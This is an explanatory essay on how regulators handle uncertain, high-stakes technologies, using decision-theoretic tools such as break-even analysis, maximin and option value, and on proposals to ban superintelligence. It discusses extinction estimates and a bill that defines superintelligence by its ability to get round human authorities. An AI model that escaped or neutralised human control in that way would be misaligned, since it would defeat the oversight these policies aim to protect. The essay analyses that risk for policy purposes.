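# How regulators approach uncertain, high-stakes technologies, and how those approaches are applied to frontier AI

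## What regulators presume when the evidence is missing

A regulatory attitude is what a regulator presumes and does about a technology while evidence about it is still missing. A regulator is any body with the legal power to allow, restrict or forbid the technology, such as a legislature, a ministry or a specialised agency. Regulators have records about most of what they oversee. They know roughly how many people die on the roads each year, and how much seat belts reduce that number. A new technology has no such record. If it might also do extreme harm, regulators cannot avoid the problem by delaying a decision, because the technology will either spread or stay off the market in the meantime, and both have consequences.

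Regulators have faced this problem with genetically engineered organisms, medicines, nuclear reactors and financial products. They now face it with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems companies build on them.

Regulators take three broad attitudes when evidence is missing. The precautionary attitude is to restrict an activity that might cause grave harm before anyone has proved that it does. The strong form requires the activity's promoter to show first that it is safe. The permissive attitude, which its supporters also call permissionless innovation, is to allow the activity and act on harms once somebody has shown them. Adaptive regulation starts with provisional rules, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, through scheduled reviews, triggers or expiry dates.

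These attitudes differ in four ways. The first is whether the activity may start. The second is who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and who loses if there is none. The third is which mistake the regulator fears more: wrongful permission (allowing something that turns out to be harmful) or wrongful restriction (blocking or delaying something that would have been safe and useful). The fourth is when the rule is reviewed.

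| | Precautionary | Permissive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the activity start? | Only under restrictions; in the strong form, not until its promoter has shown that it is safe | Yes | Usually, under provisional rules |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | In the strong form, the promoter; in weak forms, still the regulator, who may act on incomplete proof | Whoever alleges harm | Varies; the rule should say who must gather the missing evidence |
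| Which error does the regulator fear more? | Wrongful permission | Wrongful restriction | Either one, if it goes uncorrected |
| When does the regulator look again? | When the science changes, if at all | When someone shows a harm | On a date or at a trigger set in advance |

The burden of proof matters most when there is no evidence. If nobody has tested a product, a strongly precautionary agency keeps it off the market because the maker hasn't shown that it is safe, while a permissive agency lets the maker sell it because critics haven't shown that it is harmful. Few governments take the same approach to every product, though. The same state can demand proof of safety for a pill and none for a phone app.

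### Risk, deep uncertainty and tail risk

Evidence can be missing in different ways. In the narrow sense, a risk is a danger for which people know the possible outcomes and can estimate how likely they are. A car insurer doesn't know which customers will crash next year, but it knows from past claims about how many will, so it can set a premium.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. An official predicting in 1990 how the internet would affect newspapers and elections had no record of past losses to consult, and would probably have missed half of the eventual effects.

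A tail risk is a small or unknown chance of an extreme outcome, named for the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve. A pandemic, for example, probably won't start in any one year, so a health ministry that plans for a typical year looks well prepared until one does. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) wants policymakers to plan for society-wide harms from AI as well as present ones, and cites COVID-19 to show how harmful it can be to overlook tail risks.

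Tail risks are not always deeply uncertain. For example, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. But when a danger is both extreme and deeply uncertain, regulators have no probability for the disaster and cannot be sure they have thought of the right disaster. Without a probability, they cannot do the usual cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. The formal arguments for and against caution start from this problem.

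### Precaution in three texts

The precautionary principle came into law through environmental policy. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging the environment before scientists had settled the matter. They called this principle the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and international bodies took it up in the 1980s. Drafters have since worded it in many ways, and quite a few disputes about it are between people who have different wordings in mind.

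Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle, and the one that governments cite most readily. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states should not postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation merely because the science is not yet certain. This rules out only one excuse for inaction. A government can still claim to respect the principle if it does nothing because the measure would cost too much, or because the damage would be slight and reversible. States also need apply the principle only "according to their capabilities", and it does not specify who must prove what.

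In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger precautionary principle. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove afterwards what injured them, according to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if researchers have not fully established some of the links between cause and effect. It does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to the "proponent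 of an activity", who must show that the activity is harmless.

No promoter could meet that demand if it were taken literally, because no number of tests can show that a thing never does harm. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The Wingspread participants left this decision to a process that they wanted to be "open, informed and democratic" and to cover a full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

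The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) came from officials who had to apply the principle and defend it to trading partners. One of their stated aims was to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially harmful effect, evaluated the scientific data and established how uncertain those data are.

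Any measure that follows must also be proportional to the EU's chosen level of protection, so a total ban is sometimes the only possible response and sometimes excessive. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term, with health taking precedence over economic considerations. They must treat comparable cases alike, stay consistent with what they have done in similar fields, and review the measure in light of new data. Permissible responses range from a binding rule to a research project or a recommendation, and the Commission accepted that the right answer may be to do nothing.

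Under the review condition, a measure stays in force as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk still looks too high, so its duration depends on the progress of research and has no fixed limit. If nobody does the research, a provisional restriction can become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Another of the Commission's conditions partly addresses this problem: a measure should be capable of making somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence. Where the law requires approval before sale, as EU law does for medicines, pesticides and food additives, that responsibility already falls on the business that wants to sell the product. In other fields officials may put the burden on the producer in a particular case, "but this cannot be made a general rule". The Wingspread group plainly disagrees with the Commission on this point.

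The versions would lead to very different decisions if, for example, two small studies suggested that a new industrial solvent harms fish and a third found no effect.

- Under Principle 15, a government that would rather leave the solvent alone cannot plead the disagreement between the studies, provided that the damage would be serious or irreversible and a cost-effective measure is at hand. It can still plead expense.
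- Under the Wingspread statement, it should act now, and the manufacturer has to show that the solvent is harmless.
- Under the Commission's guidelines, officials first evaluate the three studies. They might then limit discharges into rivers, have the manufacturer pay for a larger study, and come back to the question when the results are in.

None of these texts is legally binding by itself. Rio produced a declaration, the Wingspread group was made up of private individuals, and the Commission described its guidelines as general guidance that does not change the treaties. They have influence through the statutes and court rulings that draw on them. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes precaution part of environmental policy, and according to EUR-Lex, the principle also applies in practice to food law, consumer policy and health.

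### Permission, with remedies afterwards

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) argues for the permissive position on AI. He describes the choice as one between a red light and a green light, and favors the green light, meaning that the law should generally treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty".

Thierer's main argument is that precaution prevents learning. Engineers find the faults in a design by running it and watching it fail, and those failures lead to better and cheaper products. A rule that forbids a trial until its outcome is certain also prevents engineers from learning what the outcome would have been. The losses are hard to see because nobody can point to a product that never appeared. Thierer adds that rules written in advance cover only the harms that somebody foresaw, so a precautionary regime can be too strict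 about hypothetical problems and still miss the real one. For harms that do occur, he relies on existing remedies: lawsuits for damages, class actions, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection.

He does support the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet that standard and some algorithmic profiling by the police may, but that the great majority of AI applications do not.

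Thierer's test is hard to apply to a tail risk. His list includes "catastrophic", but he also requires critics to prove the danger with risk analysis, which they can't do when nobody can estimate its probability, however large the danger is. Remedies after the fact have a related weakness, since a lawsuit helps only if the defendant can pay and money can repair the damage. Thierer also describes almost every version of precaution as "guilty until proven innocent", which fits the Wingspread statement but describes Principle 15 poorly.

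A related argument for holding back starts from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to legal questions, argues that when regulators know little about a technology, prescriptive rules often do more harm than good, so regulators should address only demonstrated market failures. But option value can also support a much more active policy, depending on which choices are in danger of being lost. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible has an overwhelming reason to make radical efforts now to keep options open.

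### Rules made to be revised

Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommend adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies in general. Their paper, dated 8 September 2026, belongs to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier*, a series from George Washington University on regulating during rapid innovation. They name four features that emerging technologies often share:

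1. Information is scarce at the start.
2. The technology keeps changing, in repeated rounds.
3. Extreme outcomes are possible, good as well as bad.
4. People react to the rules, for instance by getting round them or by turning against them.

They propose adaptive regulation to deal with scarce information and constant change. The regulator periodically reviews how a rule has worked and updates it each time. For extreme outcomes, they recommend specifying the outcome first, then using scenario planning so that officials can imagine it before it happens. For reactions, they would combine prevention with preparations for coping with any harm that still occurs. They also treat regulation itself as having both benefits and risks, since a rule that reduces one danger may create another.

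They handle extreme outcomes separately, which matters because periodic review works only if the regulator can survive its mistakes and learn from them. An irreversible disaster leaves no chance to do so. Even a regulator that promises to revise its rules must decide how strict the first rules should be, and calling the approach "adaptive" doesn't settle that.

Regulators may also fail to carry out the reviews they promise. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that American agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. He uses the figures to argue against rigid rules, but they are an equally good reason to doubt that later reviews will happen. The design of the review probably affects whether it leads to changes. In *Evidence-First Regulation*, another paper in the George Washington series, Wegener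 proposes scheduled, nonbinding reviews in which officials compare the assumptions behind a rule with what happened. An expiry date has more force, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these attitudes face a timing problem that David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Britain, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a society can still easily change its course but does not know what the effects will be. Once the effects are plain, firms have invested, people have arranged their lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, nobody could have listed what the private car would do to air, streets and suburbs, and by the time people could, planners had laid out whole cities for cars.

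A precautionary regulator acts while a technology is still easy to control but has to rely on guesses, whereas a permissive one waits for knowledge and risks finding that control has become very difficult. Collingridge's own advice was close to the adaptive attitude. He wanted innovation to proceed in steps small and slow enough for people to learn from, with flexible designs, dispersed decisions and little harm from each mistake. He also advised against technologies whose design makes this kind of trial and error impossible. This advice applies to the technology as well as the rule, so anyone who hopes to regulate AI adaptively also has to ask whether AI companies are developing it in steps small enough to learn from.

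The dilemma is worse when a technology develops quickly, because there is less time while it is still easy to change. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" to describe how lawmakers are constantly trying to catch up with technical change.

### Why frontier AI is a hard instance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, gave an early definition of the "frontier AI models" that regulation would cover. These are highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The definition includes models that only might be dangerous, because many of the proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows whether a given model is.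 The researchers concede that the definition is too imprecise for a statute. As a first filter they suggest the amount of training computation, an idea that legislators have since turned into compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a model falls under a rule.

Regulators usually ask whether a product is safe for its intended use. That test is hard to apply to a foundation model, which has no single intended use. The same model can summarise a contract, find a flaw in a program and answer questions about chemistry, and other firms build it into products that its developer never sees. Anderljung and colleagues name three related difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected; a developer cannot reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm; and the capabilities can spread quickly to others, which lets users bypass the safeguards.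 In Collingridge's terms, a model's effects are unusually hard to know early on, and its public release may be hard to undo.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the pace of AI progress with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The estimated doubling time is 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

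These estimates are for software tasks and are sensitive to the choice of task. When METR changed its set of tasks and its testing software, its estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Even the slowest estimate is fast compared with the pace of legislation. If a legislature reviews its AI rules every two years and the trend holds, models at the second review would handle tasks about 13 times as long as at the first with a doubling time of 196 days, and around 300 times as long with a doubling time of 89 days.

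Regulators will not find a common view among experts of where frontier AI is heading. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting, whom it calls superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a first analysis of that survey, found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

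The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) illustrates how wide that uncertainty is. The survey, from April and May 2026, used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The typical forecast therefore leaves room for both 2039 and 2065, dates that would call for very different laws.

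Short-range forecasts have also been unreliable. Panelists in the same survey predicted the longest task an AI model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One result on one benchmark is weak evidence about 2050, but it fits a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites earlier research in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks.

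## How caution and permission are argued for when the worst case is extreme

A simple way to choose between the two errors, wrongful permission and wrongful restriction, is to compare their expected costs. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, L the loss if the regulator allows a harmful technology, and B the benefit that people miss if the regulator blocks a safe one. Allowing the technology has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The regulator should allow it only if the first cost is lower, which is true when

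p < B / (B + L)

If B is 100, in whatever unit, the threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

| Loss if the technology is harmful (L) | Allow only if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A regulator who puts p at 2 percent should therefore allow the technology in the first row and block it in the other two. This causes little trouble with most products, because the possible loss is modest and tests give a fair idea of p. When the worst case is extreme, the decision depends on p, the number regulators know least about, and the threshold can be too low for anyone to say whether p is above or below it. Regulators would need records of tens of thousands of similar technologies to tell a probability of 0.01 percent from one of 0.02 percent by experience.

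Frontier AI has no such record, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about it. Individual guesses about the risk of human extinction vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent (Common Dreams, *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

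Rearranging the same formula shows that blocking becomes the better choice when the ratio of loss to benefit exceeds (1 − p) / p. At Hinton's 20 percent, the loss has to be more than 4 times the benefit. The threshold rises to 9 times at 10 percent, about 32 times at 3 percent, and about 262 times at 0.38 percent. Someone who counts extinction as the loss may think it easily exceeds all of these thresholds. A person who expects AI to bring enormous benefits can accept the same p and L and still favour permission, because the choice depends on the size of the loss relative to the benefit.

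The formula also allows only two answers, yes and no. Herzog's more elaborate simulation of the trade-off, in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, found much the same for existential risks, with either prohibition or laissez-faire as the solution. The formula also treats a block as permanent and completely effective, although in practice people may evade a ban and a delay may end.

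### Break-even analysis

Officials who cannot estimate p can use break-even analysis. They work out how much risk a proposed rule would have to remove to be worth its cost, then judge whether it could plausibly remove that much.

Suppose a licensing rule for AI developers would cost $2 billion a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion. The rule would cover its cost if it lowered the annual chance of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Officials who think the annual chance is about 0.1 percent would need to believe that licensing removes a fifth of it to justify the rule. If they think the chance is 0.01 percent, even a rule that eliminated the risk would cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

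In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard Kennedy School working paper 262), Gibson and Tang (2025) include break-even analysis among the methods for judging AI rules when standard cost-benefit analysis is unsuitable. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, but keep monitoring how a rule works and be willing to reconsider it.

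The method helps by replacing the impossible question of how likely the catastrophe is with a question about a particular rule. It stops being useful when the loss gets very large. For a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 trillion dollars, the same licensing rule breaks even if it lowers the annual risk by 1 in 500,000, and nobody can say whether a rule lowers or raises the risk by that amount. Almost any proposal then passes, including proposals that contradict each other.

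Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because the precautionary principle and the right to life apply even though scientists do not agree on the probability. They point out that experts generally accept that the risk is above zero. A risk above zero may be enough to create a duty to act, but it doesn't settle how much a state should give up to reduce it.

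Regulators have also made the opposite mistake of treating an unquantified risk as no risk. According to *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. In the formula, that amounts to setting p to zero, which is a much stronger claim than saying p is unknown.

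### Maximin and the worst cases of caution

Maximin is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. A regulator who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If allowing a technology leads to a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, and blocking it leads to 0 either way, the regulator blocks it, whether the chance of harm is one in two or one in a billion.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), an article for the website Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that the maximin rule is justified when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify its costs and benefits. He thinks AI is a prime example, and that regulators who wait for precise numbers risk acting far too late. He accepts that, even under uncertainty, policymakers could decide against a regulation if they estimate that the benefits it would impede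 outweigh the harms.

Because Tokson requires the risk to be nontrivial, its probability still matters, and he offers some evidence about it. He cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. (A large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024 found that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers did, depending on the wording of the question.) He also argues that people can estimate the danger by multiplying the probabilities of its three components: that someone builds AI more capable than humans in general, that it does not share human goals, and that it then destroys or displaces humanity. Each component has some precedent, such as the many species that humans have driven to extinction.

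Errors in the guesses multiply too. With guesses of 50, 40 and 20 percent, the product is 4 percent. If each guess is twice the correct value, the true figure is 0.5 percent, and if each is half the correct value, it is 32 percent. In the table above, with L at 1,000, those two results lead to opposite decisions. Tokson's two arguments are also in some tension. If experts can estimate p, regulators can use the ordinary comparison of expected costs and don't need maximin. If p is 10 percent and the loss is as large as extinction, that comparison would usually support strict rules anyway.

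The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of this reasoning. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that "risks are on all sides of social situations", so anyone who tries to guard against every risk will find every step forbidden, including doing nothing. Kaivanto (2025) gives an example in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, but some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. Some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries, and as a group the substitutes may have replaced ozone loss with global warming.

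Restricting AI could also have very bad worst cases. A country might ban a system that would have found the vaccine for the next pandemic, or leave the technology to a government that uses it for conquest. If restriction and permission can both end in catastrophe, maximin either gives a tie or makes the choice depend on which catastrophe someone has imagined in more detail.

Under Sunstein's narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators might do best to follow maximin when people face catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend removing it. The other two are unknown probabilities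 and losses with a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more likely than one would expect. Sunstein evidently considers the matter open. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) ends with what he describes as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### What waiting is worth

The arguments so far assume that the regulator decides only once. If the regulator can wait and learn, the choice has an option value, and a simple example shows how large it is.

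A technology can be released now or one period later. If it is safe, it earns 10 in the first period and 100 in the second. There is a 5 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case release earns nothing, costs 1,000, and nobody can undo it. Releasing now is worth

0.95 × 110 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 54.5

Waiting gives up the early earnings of 10. If the regulator always detects a harmful technology while waiting, it releases only safe ones, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later, and waiting is worth 95 − 50 = 45. If it has a chance q of detecting a harmful technology, waiting is worth 45 + 50q, which is more than the 54.5 from immediate release only if q is above 19 percent.

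Delay therefore has value only if somebody uses the time to run tests that could change the decision. The less likely the harm, the better those tests have to be. If the probability of harm is 1 percent instead of 5, waiting is worthwhile only if it has a better than 99 percent chance of exposing the harm.

A limited release can be better than either releasing immediately or waiting. Suppose the regulator first allows a tenth of the normal scale, which produces a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a harm of 100 if it is harmful, and always reveals which it is. The expected value is 0.95 × 101 − 0.05 × 100, or about 91. This is much better than immediate release, and better than waiting unless waiting has more than a 92 percent chance of exposing the harm. The result depends on a small release causing only a small harm, which is a reasonable assumption for a loan-scoring program but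 a poor one for a model that users can copy.

Economists have worked on this problem since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wilderness land. Development is irreversible, while land left wild can still be built on later, so the chance of learning more about the value of preservation strengthens the case for waiting. Christian Gollier and colleagues extended the argument in 2000 to activities that build up future danger, such as polluting emissions. In Kaivanto's summary of their result, greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits early on, but only if people's attitudes to risk, or the kinds of risk they face, meet certain conditions.

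Gibson and Tang apply the idea to rules as well as technologies. They suggest treating AI regulation as an investment with options attached, so that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule.

### Fat tails: Weitzman and Nordhaus

Each example so far involves one disaster of a known size. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when the possible losses from climate change have no clear upper limit. He called his result the dismal theorem.

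The argument for caution rests on the difference between thin and fat tails. A danger has a fat tail if, for example, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without end. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the losses would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and the total would settle at about 1.11. The two dangers are equally likely to cause a loss of 10. The chance of a loss of 1,000 is 0.1 percent for the first and 0.001 percent for the second, and it could take thousands of years of records to tell them apart.

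Weitzman thought that ignorance makes tails fat, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Scientists estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and they have the least data about extremes. Allowing for their uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a further loss hurts more the less people have left. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce it.

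Weitzman did not mean that literally. An analyst can always get a finite answer by capping the worst loss. In the fat-tailed example, a cap of one billion gives an expected loss of 9. But the answer then depends on the cap, and there is no good evidence for choosing one. Under Weitzman's assumptions about how much extreme losses hurt, the choice of cap changes the answer greatly. He concluded that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe can look precise while its answer comes from an arbitrary choice about the tail.

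The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, and people's aversion to ruin strong enough, for the total to grow without limit. Aversion that strong has the strange implication that a society would give up nearly all its income to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin from any source. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require a combination of temperatures that respond strongly to carbon dioxide, damage that rises steeply with temperature, and governments that do nothing as the signs appear.

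Nordhaus's last point matters most for AI. Governments have decades to change course as the planet warms. His reply also applies to AI if harms build up through many smaller accidents, because governments can respond to those too. It fails if a system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed. No theorem about probability distributions can settle which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on the AI systems themselves.

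### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) offers a middle course between release and prohibition. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some cannot switch back.

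Nobody knows at the start whether the flaw exists, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. If people initially put the probability of the flaw at 20 percent, and the flaw would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, Bayes' rule lowers their estimate to 8.4 percent after ten years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after twenty. A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up only when people have become confident that no disaster is coming.

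Surprisingly, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. To illustrate this with invented numbers in their formula, suppose the old technology grows by 1 percent a year, people discount the future at 5 percent, the new technology starts out 50 percent more productive, and each sector has an even chance of getting stuck. The table shows the worst damage a sector can risk and still adopt, as a multiple of its output under the new technology.

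| Growth of the new technology | At the start | After ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.33 | 2.89 |
| 4% a year | 1.17 | 2.08 |

The limit rises over time in both rows, but it is lower for the faster technology. The damage from a faster-growing technology would also grow faster. And when the future will be very rich anyway, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

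Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes can fully correct this. A government that cannot set such taxes can still help by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt, and several of its assumptions favor caution. The most important is that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that in another recent model, where people learn from adoption itself, faster adoption is generally better. This resembles Adam Thierer's complaint that precaution prevents learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out rival countries that might adopt first, and they value damage like any other lost output, an assumption they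 acknowledge may not hold for existential risk. Their model also needs a starting probability, so it can show how to use an estimate of p but not how to obtain one.

### Can precaution and innovation principles agree?

Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle" as a companion to the precautionary principle. Under it, EU institutions would fully assess and address the effect of every proposed rule on innovation. Some critics regard it as a lobbying device to neutralise precaution. Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both in effect require regulators to consider the harm from wrongly allowing a technology and the harm from wrongly restricting it.

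Kaivanto builds the argument on signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on imperfect tests. A regulator must decide how strong the evidence about a technology has to be before acting on it. The required strength depends on the expected loss from wrongful restriction divided by the expected loss from wrongful permission, or (1 − p)B / pL in the notation used above. If B is 100, L is 1,000 and p is 5 percent, the regulator should restrict the technology only on evidence at least 1.9 times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one. If L is 1,000,000, the regulator should allow the technology only on evidence more than 500 times as likely to come from a safe one, and few tests produce evidence that strong.

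At one extreme, no realistic result would change a decision to restrict, so the regulator should restrict without waiting for more science, as weak precaution recommends. At the other extreme, the regulator should permit without waiting, as the weak innovation principle recommends. In between, the evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. If the available tests cannot distinguish harmful technologies from safe ones at all, the middle range disappears and his rule reduces to the threshold B / (B + L). He expects something similar when people stop trusting scientists and each group follows its own view of the costs. One group then demands a shutdown, while the other demands an end to all restrictions.

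The agreement covers only method, so two regulators can both accept Kaivanto's rule, put different values on L, and reach opposite decisions. His model also requires finite costs and some estimate of p, so it cannot represent strong versions of either principle, whose supporters will not trade away safety or progress for anything else. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length, for testing particular uses of AI, but he does not think they can test general-purpose models themselves.

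### Prohibiting superintelligence, or building resilience

These arguments appear in the dispute over superintelligence, a term for AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. In October 2025, a broad group of scientists, politicians, religious leaders and other public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on its development. According to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British peer Lord Hunt, the ban would last until there is both strong public support and scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

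In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, again called for governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that slowing AI development would not remove the danger, because companies would still arrive at systems that no human can control. That month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

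By the two-error threshold, the proposal looks strong to anyone who shares its supporters' estimates. At Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, blocking is right if the loss is more than 9 times the benefit, and Miotti's version gives up less of the benefit because it leaves other kinds of AI alone. Better safety work might lower the chance of catastrophe without a ban, though perhaps not by enough. Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in one scenario and finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 14 percent. At 14 percent, blocking is still the better choice if the loss is more than about 6 times the benefit.

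A ban is harder to justify if some countries don't join it. Suppose that a group of countries gives up superintelligence but others continue, so that the chance of catastrophe falls only from 10 percent to 8. The ban then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points but gives up the same benefit, so the loss from a catastrophe has to be more than 45 times the benefit, instead of 9, to justify it. This is why Miotti insists on an international agreement. Enforcement also depends on recognising what the law forbids. The British bill defines superintelligence by its ability to neutralise or get round human authorities in ways that damage national security, and a developer may not know that a system can do this until after building it. The bill would therefore also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

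The October statement is easier to defend as an argument about option value, since it sets conditions for ending the ban. But its supporters need a reason to think that waiting would produce the missing knowledge. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is reassuring because one could have happened. A decade without a disaster is not reassuring in that way if nobody has built superintelligence. The knowledge would have to come from research on weaker systems, and if that research cannot reveal how stronger ones behave, the ban becomes permanent. Miotti might accept that outcome, since he writes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that there is no technical solution in sight for controlling AI vastly more capable than people.

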